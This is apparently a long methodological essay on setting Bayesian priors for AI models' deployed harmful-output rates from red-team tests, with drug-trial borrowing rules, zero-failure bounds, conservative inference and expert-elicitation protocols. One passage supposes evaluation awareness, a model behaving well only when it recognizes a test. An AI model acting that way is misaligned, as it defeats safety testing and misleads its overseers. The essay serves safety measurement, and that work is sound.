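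Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, argue that very vague components are usable if the analyst chooses the share and the width together. Many pairs of share and width give almost the same posterior. In the example, lowering the initial test-based share from 80% to 1.8% would compensate for the much vaguer component. The share would then be 91% after 10 failures and 7% after 50, close to the values in the table. For normal data, they show that this approach also makes the location of the vague component nearly irrelevant.

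That is a reasonable tradeoff in a drug trial, where the posterior is what matters. It works badly for a developer, who has to use the prior itself to decide whether to release the model. A prior with 98% of its probability on a component that carries almost no information would be useless for that decision, even if it led to sensible estimates a month later.

A mixture prior can also produce a posterior with two peaks when the data fall between its components. Weru and colleagues treat two pronounced peaks as a sign of unresolved conflict. The posterior mean may then be a rate that is unlikely under both components, so the analyst should report both peaks.

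### Centering the deployed rate on the test rate

The *commensurate prior* gives the deployment its own rate and centers it on the rate from the earlier data. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* does this for yes/no outcomes on the log-odds scale, which is almost the same as the log scale when failures are rare. For a converted test rate, the prior is

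ln(deployed rate) ~ Normal(ln(converted test rate), 1/τ).

The parameter τ measures how closely the two rates should agree, and 1/√τ is the transfer spread. The parameter has its own distribution, usually a *spike-and-slab*, which concentrates some probability at a high value, where the two rates nearly match, and spreads the rest over low values.

Chen and colleagues describe default settings for regression models that put the spike at τ = 200 and spread the slab over values from 0 to about 3. On the log scale, a τ of 200 is a transfer spread of 0.07, far smaller than any in OpenAI's record. A spread of 0.65 corresponds to a τ of 2.4, which is in the slab, so a developer using the defaults would treat its typical experience as poor agreement. They warn that analysts should scrutinize these settings for each problem.

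Suppose the analyst gives 80% probability to a spread of 0.65 and 20% to a spread of 2, with the forecast again at 50 per 100,000. After 10 failures in 20,000 turns, the probability of the smaller spread rises to about 92%. After 100 failures in the same number of turns, it falls to about 5%. This fall is much gentler than in the gamma mixture, because a normal distribution on the log scale gives more probability to rates far above its center than a gamma distribution does.

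This difference in the upper tail is much of the reason the gamma prior held the estimate down in the calculator hacking example. Replacing that prior, which was worth 2.4 failures, with a lognormal prior that has a median of 1.7 per 100,000 and a spread of 0.65 raises the estimate from 16 to about 28, even without a vague component. The gamma prior works well when the forecast is wrong by a factor of two or three. An analyst who worries that it could be wrong by a factor of ten or more should switch to the lognormal or add a vague component.

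τ is as hard to estimate as a0, because one test and one deployment again give only a single comparison. *Combining nonexchangeable functional or survival data sources in oncology* (2015) calls estimating this borrowing parameter "inherently difficult". But the commensurate prior has the advantage that τ translates directly into a spread that a developer can look up in its own history.

### What the FDA asks of borrowed data

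No regulator appears to have set rules for borrowing AI test results in this way. The nearest standard is the FDA's nonbinding draft guidance for drug trials, which Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, dates to January 12, 2026. The guidance accepts both static and dynamic discounting, and notes that dynamic methods protect against conflict between old and new data but have more settings to justify.

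The FDA wants the company running the trial to specify the whole prior in advance, including the discounting method and the reason for each setting. The company should list every source of earlier data, explain why it left any out, and look for evidence unfavorable to its drug. The FDA says it sometimes helps to choose the borrowing method before anyone has seen the results of the trials that will supply the earlier data.

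The FDA judges the data's relevance by their age and by differences in the patients, the treatment conditions and how researchers measured the outcome. It asks for simulations in which the prior is wrong by various amounts, and wants the prior's influence stated as an equivalent number of patients. It also expects the final report to include results under other degrees of borrowing.

Most of this carries over easily to AI. Before release, a developer could write down its graders, conversion factor, transfer spread and vague share, along with a table like the one above showing how the estimate would change with different failure counts. The prior's weight, measured in failures, already serves the same purpose as the equivalent number of patients.

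Drug companies usually borrow data from studies of similar patients, whereas red teams look for prompts that make a model fail. Red-team failure rates therefore almost always need a conversion factor. The FDA allows an assumed bias parameter of this kind if there is reliable evidence of the size of the bias.

The incentives can also be reversed. A drug company gains by borrowing favorable results, so most of the FDA's safeguards are meant to prevent too much borrowing. An AI developer whose tests found alarming failure rates may prefer to borrow too little, and dynamic discounting gives it a defensible way to do so. Finally, a trial follows its patients and measures their outcomes according to a protocol, while a failure in deployment is counted only if a grader or user notices it.

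### When deployment counts miss failures

In all three designs, a low failure count in deployment counts as evidence against a higher forecast from testing. If the count is low because the monitoring is poor, using these designs means discarding sound test evidence.

Suppose the true rate is 50 failures per 100,000 turns, as the tests indicated. The test-based prior is centered on that rate and, because of its good record, gets as much weight as 10 observed failures. In the first 40,000 turns the model fails 20 times, but the grader catches only 2 of them.

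| Analysis | Share left on the test-based prior | Estimate per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Test-based prior alone | 100% | 20 |
| 80/20 mixture | 8% | 7 |
| 80/20 mixture, corrected for 10% recall | 95% | 51 |

The uncorrected mixture gives the worst estimate because it discards the test evidence, the only evidence raising the estimate. If the prior were worth 2.4 failures, the estimate would be about 10 without the vague component and 9 with it, because there would be little test evidence to lose.

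The correction in the last row multiplies the number of turns by the grader's recall. Checking 40,000 turns with a grader that catches 10% of failures is equivalent to checking 4,000 turns with a perfect grader, and 2 failures in 4,000 turns matches the forecast rate. The correction requires an estimate of recall on real traffic, which a developer may not have at launch. If recall is uncertain, it should get its own distribution, so that the analysis allows for a low count to come from either a safe model or a weak grader.

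Until a developer has measured recall, it can make the rule one-sided by restricting the vague component to rates above the forecast. High counts would still displace the test-based prior quickly, but low counts would reduce the estimate only through ordinary updating. In the example, the estimate would stay at about 20 instead of falling to 7. The drawback is a slower response when a model really is safer than its tests suggested.

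## Setting a prior when tests found no failures

GPT-5.4 passed every one of OpenAI's Challenging Prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but failed 11.4 times per 100,000 turns once people were using it. When a model passes every test, an analyst has no test failure rate to multiply by a conversion factor, but the result still provides an upper limit.

After *n* independent prompts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this old statistical rule to safety tests. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, can lower it to about 0.6% if the model never fails, which is still nine times GPT-5.4's deployed harassment rate. Lowering the bound to that model's self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000 would take about 81,000 prompts without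 a failure.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. For 1% versus 0.5%, 520 prompts without a failure raise the odds of the lower rate by a factor of 14. The factor is 1.3 for 0.1% versus 0.05%, and 1.03 for 0.01% versus 0.005%, which is almost no evidence. At the higher rates, even one failure in 520 prompts can be reassuring, because a model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times.

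### The starting prior determines the estimate

After a test with no failures, the posterior mean is roughly the number of pseudo-failures in the starting prior divided by *n*, so the analyst's choice of prior determines the numerator. The table shows the results after 1,000 clean prompts.

| Starting prior | Pseudo-failures | Mean, per 100,000 | 95% upper limit, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 100 | 299 |
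| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 50 | 192 |
| Weaker still | 0.1 | 10 | 58 |

The uniform prior gives nearly the same upper limit as the 3/*n* rule. The Jeffreys prior halves the posterior mean, and a supposedly vaguer prior cuts it by another factor of five. Starting from zero pseudo-failures would give an estimate of exactly zero.

A developer with earlier releases can center the prior on their deployed failure rates instead of picking one of these. The typical deployed rate across OpenAI's harmful-content categories was 18 per 100,000 turns. A model with that rate would average 0.18 failures in 1,000 real turns, so finding no failures in a sample of that size should hardly change a prior centered on that rate.

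### Discounting and converting a zero

Discounting the test results by a weight a0 leaves the failure count at zero but reduces the effective number of prompts, so the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(a0 × *n*). A weight of 0.1 makes 1,000 prompts count as 100 and raises the bound from 0.3% to 3%.

The formula for deriving the weight from the transfer spread, 1/(1 + *s*²*x*₀), gives a test with no failures full weight, because *x*₀ is zero. This is roughly right, since the counting error is then so large that the conversion error adds little to it. Starting from the Jeffreys prior and treating the conversion error as lognormal, a spread of 0.75 raises the converted upper limit by about 43%, which is the same effect as multiplying the number of prompts by a weight of 0.7. For a category with no history, where the spread is 1.17, the equivalent weight is about 0.46.

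A badly wrong conversion factor causes a much larger error. The non-violent wrongdoing test seems to have had about 300 prompts, which gives a bound of 1%. The average factor from the three earlier models was 0.0019, so the converted bound would have been 1.9 failures per 100,000 turns. The deployed rate was six times that. With the factor of 0.019 from OpenAI's April scores for GPT-5.2, the bound would have been 19 per 100,000, well above the deployed rate.

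### Clean red-team results and clean traffic

If graders find no failures in 1,000 turns sampled from real traffic, the deployed failure rate is below about 300 per 100,000, provided the graders catch every failure. This bound needs no conversion because the turns came from deployment. If a model instead passes 1,000 red-team prompts that normally produce failures 300 times as often as real traffic, the bound is divided by 300, which gives about 1 per 100,000. This bound is 300 times tighter if the conversion factor is right, but a test with no failures provides no evidence about whether it is.

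Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, describe a stress test whose bound applies to real use without a conversion factor. The tester includes a larger share of the riskiest types of input than real use does, but draws the inputs within each type as they occur in real use. The test failure rate should then be at least as high as the deployed rate. A red team usually writes its own prompts, so this reasoning applies only if its prompts about a topic are at least as likely to cause failures as real ones. The tests must also cover every type of input that users will send.

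Kaur points out that a red team's failure to break a model is informative only if the same team would probably have broken a less safe one. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One unsuccessful campaign then shifts the odds toward "safe" by a factor of 9, about as much as 4,400 fixed-list prompts with no failures do in Kaur's example. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five unsuccessful campaigns together shift the odds slightly less than that. These rates are invented. A developer would have to estimate its own red team's rates by testing the team on models whose safety it already knows.

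All of these calculations treat the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that this assumption can make the results extremely optimistic. In their model, a failure is followed by another failure with probability λ. If failures cluster, long runs of clean tests are more likely even when the overall failure rate is high. With λ at 0.9, the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean tests is about 2.9%, compared with 0.3% under independence. Evaluation awareness could be a bigger problem, because if a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, running more tests that it recognizes would not reveal its failures.

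### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few experts could say whether their beliefs amount to half a pseudo-failure or a whole one. An expert might say only, "I'm 90% confident that the failure rate is below 50 per 100,000." Infinitely many priors fit that statement. *Conservative Bayesian inference* finds the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion, so the result doesn't depend on a curve chosen for convenience. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, with nuclear protection software as a main example.

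For the expert above, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Put the 90% as high as the statement allows, at exactly 50 per 100,000.
2. Before any testing, the worst place for the other 10% is a failure rate of 100%. The expected failure rate is then 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%.
3. Suppose the model then handles 1,000 representative turns without a failure. A model that always fails is now impossible. The 10% does the most harm at a rate low enough to have plausibly survived the test but high enough to raise the average. Here, that rate is about 154 per 100,000.
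4. A model with a rate of 50 would pass all 1,000 turns with probability 61%, and one with a rate of 154 would pass with probability 21%. Bayes' rule cuts the 10% to 3.8%.
5. The worst-case expected failure rate is 0.962 × 50 + 0.038 × 154, or 54 per 100,000.

Bishop and colleagues calculated the worst case for several other beliefs and test lengths. The last column of the table is for an expert who is 90% confident that the rate is below 50 and, as part of that 90%, gives a 50% chance that the system never fails.

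| Clean turns | 90% confident | 99% confident | 90% confident, with a 50% chance of no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,045 | 1,050 | 10,020 |
| 10 | 424 | 85 | 396 |
| 100 | 89 | 54 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 54 | 50 | 19 |

(All rates are expected failures per 100,000 turns.)

The method can also find the lowest confidence that the evidence supports. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) ask how many fatality-free miles a self-driving car would need to support 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The classical answer is 275 million. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than humans needs only 69 million, while one who starts 10% confident needs 476 million. The requirements differ because the assessors start at different odds and must both reach 19 to 1, which is equivalent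 to 95% confidence. The first starts at 9 to 1, so the miles must roughly double the odds. The second starts at 1 to 9, so the miles must multiply the odds by 171.

### When the worst case is too pessimistic

Bishop and colleagues concede that nobody could release anything on these terms using prior beliefs alone. To claim an expected failure rate of 1 in 1,000 before testing, an expert would have to be 99.91% sure that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. But they argue that clean evidence helps quickly. In the table, the first ten clean turns cut the worst case from 10,045 to 424.

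But more clean turns cannot bring the estimate below 50, because the worst-case prior assigns no probability to lower rates. Bishop and colleagues suggest two ways around this. The expert could assign some probability to the system having no faults at all, as in the last column. That is reasonable for a simple program with a formal proof of correctness, but hard to defend for a language model that picks its words partly at random. Alternatively, the expert could state a second belief, such as 30% confidence that the rate is below 5 per 100,000. Bishop and colleagues doubt this would be reliable, because experts are poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution.

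Salako and colleagues reply instead that if the worst-case prior looks absurd, the expert probably knows something that the stated beliefs left out, and should look for evidence to justify adding it. They also warn that a strange prior may be the limiting case of plausible ones, in which case the expert can't rule it out just because the result is unwelcome.

For an AI developer, the worst case is more useful as a check than as the prior itself. If a gamma prior gives an estimate of 5 per 100,000 after a clean test and the conservative method gives 54, most of the apparent safety comes from the assumed shape of the gamma prior. The two-point prior is the worst case for the expected failure rate, but generally not for the chance of getting through the next million turns without a failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako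 and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case results for probabilities of that second kind.

### Using a predecessor's clean record

An earlier model may have handled far more real turns without a particular failure than any test could cover. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) calculates how much future use such a record supports. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no dangerous faults. If the system has run for some time without a failure, the probability that it will run without one for a further period five times as long is at least 94%. The worst case is a fault that had about a 70% chance of staying hidden so far and has a more than 80% chance of causing a failure in the longer period.

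A failure rate of exactly zero isn't credible for a chatbot, but the argument works almost as well if the rate is low enough to add little risk over the period in question. If the number of users is constant, two months without a failure support confidence in the next ten. If the number of users has been rising steadily from zero, they support confidence in only about the next three, because the same amount of use happens sooner. A single failure invalidates the argument, so it suits catastrophic failures that should never happen, not harassment.

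The calculation assumes that the system doesn't change. For a new model, the developer first has to show that the changes didn't make it less safe. If the new model is at least as safe as the old one, any error from using the old model's record will be on the pessimistic side. Salako and colleagues work out what happens when the developer is confident of this but not certain.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, for each of two models, that the failure rate is at most 1 per 100,000, and 95% confident that the new model is no worse than the old one. The table uses their formula to calculate the lowest confidence, consistent with these beliefs, that the new model's failure rate is at most 100 per 100,000.

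| Old model's clean turns | New model untested | New model has 1,000 clean turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 89.5% | 95.8% |
| 4,600 | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| 100,000 | 86.2% | 94.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.2% |

The old model's clean record at first adds support for the new model, but as the record grows, it badly weakens that support. A million clean turns rule out nearly everything except an old model that is close to perfect. The stated beliefs leave a 5% chance that the new model is worse, and they allow all of that 5% to fall in the case where the old model is nearly perfect.

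Few people would believe that, but anyone who doesn't must say so explicitly. The assessor needs to believe the new model is 95% likely to be no worse *however good the old one was*. A long clean record then doesn't change the 95%, and the confidence in the bottom row would be at least about 95%. The developer therefore needs evidence about how often new models are worse than their predecessors, including when the predecessors were very good.

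OpenAI's record doesn't support confidence anywhere near 95% for ordinary failures. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, deployed failure rates fell in only five of eight harmful-content categories. A weaker claim, such as "no more than three times as bad", is easier to justify, and the developer can then triple the bound from the old model's record. Confidence also depends on the kind of change. Salako and colleagues expect it to be very high when a new version only adds an independent safety monitor, because every remaining failure would also have been a failure without the monitor. That reasoning applies to adding an output filter to an unchanged model, but not to retraining the model.

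### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Two models can each pass a test with no failures and still carry very different risks. Suppose each model answers 1,000 prompts once without failing. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each prompt. The second has a 2% chance of failing on each of ten prompts, which makes its average failure rate across the test at least 20 per 100,000, yet it had about an 82% chance of passing all ten. Sampling many replies to each prompt, or reading the probabilities the model assigns to a harmful reply, would distinguish the two.

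Anthropic's method for forecasting rare behaviors uses this extra information:

1. Estimate each test prompt's probability *p* of producing the failure.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to estimate how risky the worst prompt in 100,000 or a million will be.

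The researchers also combine the extended line with the probabilities of the less risky prompts to forecast the chance *R* of at least one failure in *n* turns. An analyst can convert *R* to a failure rate per turn with −ln(1−*R*)/*n*. If *R* is 26% over 10,000 turns, the rate is about 3 failures per 100,000 turns. This rate can serve as the center of a prior once the analyst adjusts it for any difference between the test prompts and real traffic.

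In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of *R* from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of 20 on average (on a log scale). Forecasts of the riskiest prompt's failure probability were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time. Many of these probabilities were far too small to matter in practice. The method did better in a smaller experiment that measured failures by sampling actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the average error for the riskiest prompt was a factor of about 1.5.

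If a typical error is a factor of 20, the transfer spread is about 3.8, and the prior carries less than a tenth of the weight of one real failure. Extrapolation can still center the prior better than assuming an arbitrary half-failure, but almost any deployment data should override that prior.

Those tests drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can be far too low when the evaluation set happens to miss a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. The line tends to run slightly too high, which errs on the side of caution, but in this case it describes only the safer prompts. In one of their experiments, adversarially optimized prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

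They also tried the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, by factors of 5 to 246 at the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst. The forecasts used only 44 prompts, so a larger test would probably do better. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to forecast. The ICML abstract *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* describes the same error analysis and the same two main experiments, so it appears to be another version of this paper and not an independent finding.

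Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its riskiest prompts fit the line. Doing this with a method designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. They caution that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, so a developer would need separate tests to check the result. A developer that doesn't fine-tune the model this way can add rare, dangerous kinds of prompt to the test set and weight them by their share of traffic. If it can't name those kinds in advance, it should extend the prior further above the extrapolated rate than below it.

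## Getting missing numbers from experts

A company launching its first product may have thorough test results but no failure rates from earlier deployments to compare them with. A developer with several releases can also add a tool or enter a market that its records don't cover. In both cases, someone has to use judgment to estimate the missing numbers. Four are often missing, and an expert can estimate each one by answering a question with a count.

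| Missing number | Question for the expert |
|---|---|
| Conversion factor | Of the first 100,000 real turns, how many will our grader flag for harassment? |
| Transfer spread | Of ten converted test results like this one, how many will be within a factor of 3 of the deployed rate? |
| Traffic share | Of 10,000 random turns, how many will involve a quarrel with a real person? |
| Chance of an untested failure type | Of 20 releases like this one, how many would have a new kind of failure in at least 3 of every 100,000 turns? |

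The analyst then turns the answers into parameters. Suppose the test failure rate is 21% and the expert's middle estimate is 50 flagged turns, a rate of 0.0005. The conversion factor is then 0.0005/0.21, or 1/420. If the expert expects 7 of 10 conversions to be within a factor of 3, the transfer spread is ln(3)/1.04, or 1.06, because 70% of a normal distribution lies within 1.04 standard deviations of its center.

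If an expert answers that 2 releases in 20 would have an untested type of failure, that means a 10% chance of one, which should stay a separate part of the prior. If such a failure would occur about 20 times in 100,000 turns, it adds an average of 2 failures per 100,000 turns, but the true rate is probably either close to 0 or around 20.

### Why counts are better than weights

Statisticians who use power priors in medicine have sometimes asked experts about the discount weight. Rietbergen and colleagues (2011), in *Incorporation of historical data in the analysis of randomized therapeutic trials*, propose that experts rank past studies by relevance to the new one and that the analyst set fixed weights to match the ranking. In *Expert Elicitation of Study Weights for Bayesian Analysis and Meta-Analysis*, four experts set the weights themselves for four past studies through an online Delphi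 exercise, and the researchers report some difficulties with the panel.

A ranking is easier to give than a weight, but it doesn't determine the weights. For example, weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 give the same ranking as 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The right weight also depends on how many failures the test found, so few engineers would have any intuition about it.

Rietbergen (2016), in *Quantitative Evidence Synthesis with Power Priors*, defends consulting experts because ignoring a past study is also a judgment, equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. That is right, but Rietbergen also concedes that nobody can test how accurate such judgments are. A developer, however, can test a forecast of flagged turns within weeks of release.

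Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, show how to get a weight without asking for one. They were planning MYPAN, a trial of two drugs for a rare blood vessel disease in children, for which about 40 patients seemed feasible. Fifteen specialists met for two days:

1. On the first day, each specialist privately estimated the remission rate on the standard drug, and gave a second rate that they were 75% sure the true one exceeded. They also gave the chance that the newer drug was better, and the chance that it was worse by more than ten percentage points.
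2. A statistician showed each specialist the curves their answers implied, and they revised the answers until the curves looked right.
3. The group discussed the answers and agreed on a single set.
4. On the second day, the organizers described a related trial with 70 patients on each drug, mostly adults with a similar disease. They kept the results hidden.
5. The group judged how remission rates would differ between the two kinds of patient. For the standard drug, they gave a 55% chance that the rate was higher in the related trial, and a 25% chance that it was lower by more than ten points.
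6. The organizers revealed the results and combined them with the first day's prior.

The 70 patients per drug counted as about 12 for the remission rate on the standard drug (a weight of 0.17) and about 9 for the comparison between drugs (a weight of 0.13), so no single a0 would have represented what the specialists believed. If they had answered 50% and 45% in step 5, and similarly for the newer drug, the related trial would have received almost no weight.

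Keeping the results hidden also prevented double counting. An expert who knows about the red team's 21% and then predicts 50 flagged turns has already taken the test into account. If the analyst then multiplies that prediction by the likelihood of the test results, the analyst counts the test twice. A developer can either ask for predictions before showing the results and update afterward, or show the results first and treat the answers as the finished prior.

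### From three answers to a curve

Suppose an expert gives a median conversion factor of 1/400, with a 90% range from 1/4,000 to 1/40. The analyst can turn this into a prior as follows:

1. Both ends of the range are a factor of 10 from the median, so a normal distribution on the log scale fits all three answers.
2. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the center. The log standard deviation is therefore ln(10)/1.645, or 1.40.
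3. The prior weight is about 1/1.40², or 0.51 failures.
4. With a test failure rate of 21%, the median deployed rate is 52.5 failures per 100,000 turns, and the 90% range is about 5 to 525.

The expert's judgment therefore carries less weight than one observed failure. The formula is rough when the spread is this wide, but matching the log-scale variance exactly gives 0.9 failures and matching the mean and variance gives 0.16, both still less than one. If graders then found 4 failures in 20,000 turns, a gamma prior equivalent to 0.51 failures would give an estimate of 21.5 per 100,000, compared with 20 from the data alone.

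The judgment still matters before release, when there are no data. It gives about a 5% chance that more than 500 turns in 100,000 will fail, and a developer might reasonably hold back a model because of that.

An expert's "best guess" could mean the most probable value, the median or the mean, which for this expert are 7, 52.5 and 140 failures per 100,000 turns. If the expert gives the most probable value and the analyst takes it for the median, the whole prior shifts down by a factor of more than 7. SaferAI, a nonprofit that builds quantitative models of AI risk, treats experts' best guesses as most probable values because experts tend to report those. For rare failures, it is safer to ask for the number that the true rate is equally likely to fall above or below.

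The choice of distribution also matters. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe SaferAI's approach, which uses beta distributions for probabilities and PERT distributions for quantities such as the number of attackers. A PERT distribution is a beta distribution stretched between a minimum and a maximum, so it gives zero probability to anything above the maximum. That matters less for SaferAI's risk models, which don't update on deployment data, but it rules out PERT for a deployed failure rate, because no amount of data could move the estimate above the maximum.

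Some analysts let experts draw the distribution. In *Bayesian treatment comparison using parametric mixture priors computed from elicited histograms*, 17 physicians did this by placing chips in bins for a 70-patient trial in a childhood kidney disease. The literature review *Prior Elicitation for Use in Clinical Trial Design and Analysis* found that 8 of 42 articles on consulting experts for clinical trials used methods that don't assume a standard curve, including histograms. For failure rates, bins of equal width would put nearly every plausible rate in the first bin, so each bin should be about three times as wide as the last (1 to 3, 3 to 10, 10 to 30 and so on). If an expert has 20 chips, each represents 5%, so the expert can't give a bin a probability between 0% and 5%, although the worst outcomes often have probabilities in that range.

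### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s. Experts read the same briefing and privately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of where they agree and disagree, the experts revise, and the process repeats until the estimates settle. Anonymity keeps a senior person from dominating, but people may still move their estimates toward the middle without learning anything. The method is also slow. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) put a typical three-round study at three to four months and note that a risk assessment of five US nuclear plants involved several hundred experts over several years.

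*IDEA*, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate, is a shorter version with an open discussion:

1. Each expert investigates the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two.
2. The experts see one another's estimates and discuss them, mainly to share evidence and find out whether they have understood the question in the same way.
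3. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. The analyst combines the second set mathematically. Nobody has to agree.

Experts choose their own confidence levels in IDEA, so the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level. The usual linear method works badly for rare failures. Suppose an expert's best guess is 50 per 100,000 and they are 70% confident that the rate is between 10 and 250. Stretching both sides by 90/70 gives a 90% range from −1 to 307, which includes negative rates. Fitting a lognormal distribution to the expert's numbers instead gives a 90% range from 4 to 640.

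### The Sheffield method and Cooke's classical model

In the *Sheffield method*, the group agrees on a single distribution. The experts review a shared evidence file and privately write down their medians and ranges. The facilitator then plots everyone's curves side by side, and the experts explain their differences. Finally, the facilitator asks what an impartial observer would believe after seeing the evidence and hearing the whole discussion, and the group adjusts one curve until everyone accepts it as an answer to that question. Experts can accept the curve without giving up their own opinions. The MYPAN meeting worked similarly. Hampson and colleagues chose a group agreement because the specialists had different kinds of experience, which would have been hard to weigh with a formula.

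Roger Cooke's *classical model* weights experts by their record on questions whose answers the analyst already knows, called seed questions:

1. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for about ten seed questions and for the questions of interest.
2. The analyst counts how many true answers fall in each of the four intervals these numbers create. For a well-calibrated expert, the long-run shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
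3. If the observed shares are *s*ᵢ and the expected ones *p*ᵢ, the analyst computes 2N × Σ*s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) for *N* questions. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly, from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
4. An information score rewards narrow distributions. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.
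5. The analyst averages the experts' distributions using these weights.

Suppose the true answers to ten questions fall into a careful expert's four intervals 1, 4, 5 and 0 times, and into an overconfident expert's 3, 2, 2 and 3 times. The careful expert's calibration score is 0.68, and the overconfident expert's is 0.0018. Even if the overconfident expert's information score is twice as high, they get only about 1/190 of the careful expert's weight.

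| Protocol | Contact between experts | Source of the final distribution | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written rounds | Analyst summarizes the last round | Slow, with pressure to converge |
| IDEA | One discussion between two private estimates | Analyst averages the second estimates | Experts choose their own confidence levels |
| Sheffield | Facilitated discussion | The group agrees on it | Confident speakers can dominate |
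| Classical model | Little or none needed | Analyst weights experts by score | Needs about ten good seed questions |

IDEA is probably the best default for a developer, because it takes less time than Delphi and keeps disagreements visible. The classical model is attractive for a company that has unpublished deployed rates from older products, because it can use them as seed questions for outside experts. But the calibration score assumes that the questions are independent. OpenAI's conversion factors all rose together from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, so eight seed questions about one release could provide little more information than one, and an expert could score very well or very badly by luck.

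### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

Unless the experts agree on one distribution, the analyst has to combine several. Suppose an optimist expects 10 failures per 100,000 turns and a pessimist expects 250, and each is 90% sure that the true rate is within a factor of 4 of their estimate. Analysts commonly pool such distributions by averaging either probabilities or quantiles. Averaging probabilities means averaging the chances the two experts give that the true rate exceeds any given value. Averaging quantiles means averaging their 5th percentiles, their medians, their 95th percentiles and so on.

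| Distribution | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance of more than 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 2.5 | 10 | 40 | almost zero |
| Pessimist | 62.5 | 250 | 1,000 | 21% |
| Average of probabilities | 3.4 | 50 | 736 | 10% |
| Average of quantiles, log scale | 12.5 | 50 | 200 | 0.3% |
| Average of quantiles, ordinary scale | 32.5 | 130 | 520 | 5% |

(All rates are failures per 100,000 turns.)

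Averaging the experts' probabilities and averaging their quantiles on the log scale give the same median, but the chance of more than 500 failures differs by a factor of about 30. Averaging quantiles produces a curve exactly as narrow as each expert's own, however much they disagree. The experts' estimates here differ by a factor of 25, so at least one is badly wrong, yet the curve from averaging quantiles would still count as much as 1.4 observed failures. The curve from averaging probabilities has a log-scale spread of 1.8 and counts as much as 0.3 observed failures.

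For a prior on a deployed failure rate, averaging the experts' probabilities is the better choice because it preserves their disagreement. When several well-calibrated experts differ only a little, the average is somewhat wider than it needs to be, but this does little harm because data quickly outweigh a wide prior.

When experts supply several numbers that the analyst will multiply, SaferAI's method draws all of them from one expert at a time. Suppose an optimistic expert thinks that 1 turn in 1,000 invites harassment and that the model fails on 5% of those turns, which gives 5 failures per 100,000 turns. A pessimistic expert thinks that 1 turn in 50 invites harassment and that the model fails on 40% of those, which gives 800. If the analyst draws the two numbers separately, half the probability goes to mixtures of the two experts' estimates, which give 40 or 100 failures, and neither expert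 believes those values.

### How accurate the estimates are

The best evidence on these protocols comes from outside AI. *Cross validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analyzed 33 studies that had used the classical model, calculating weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and testing them on the rest. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies, on a score that combines calibration with informativeness. But the gain came from narrower distributions, and calibration on the held-out questions was somewhat worse than with equal weights. Calibration matters more than informativeness for a developer setting a prior, so this is only modest support for performance weights.

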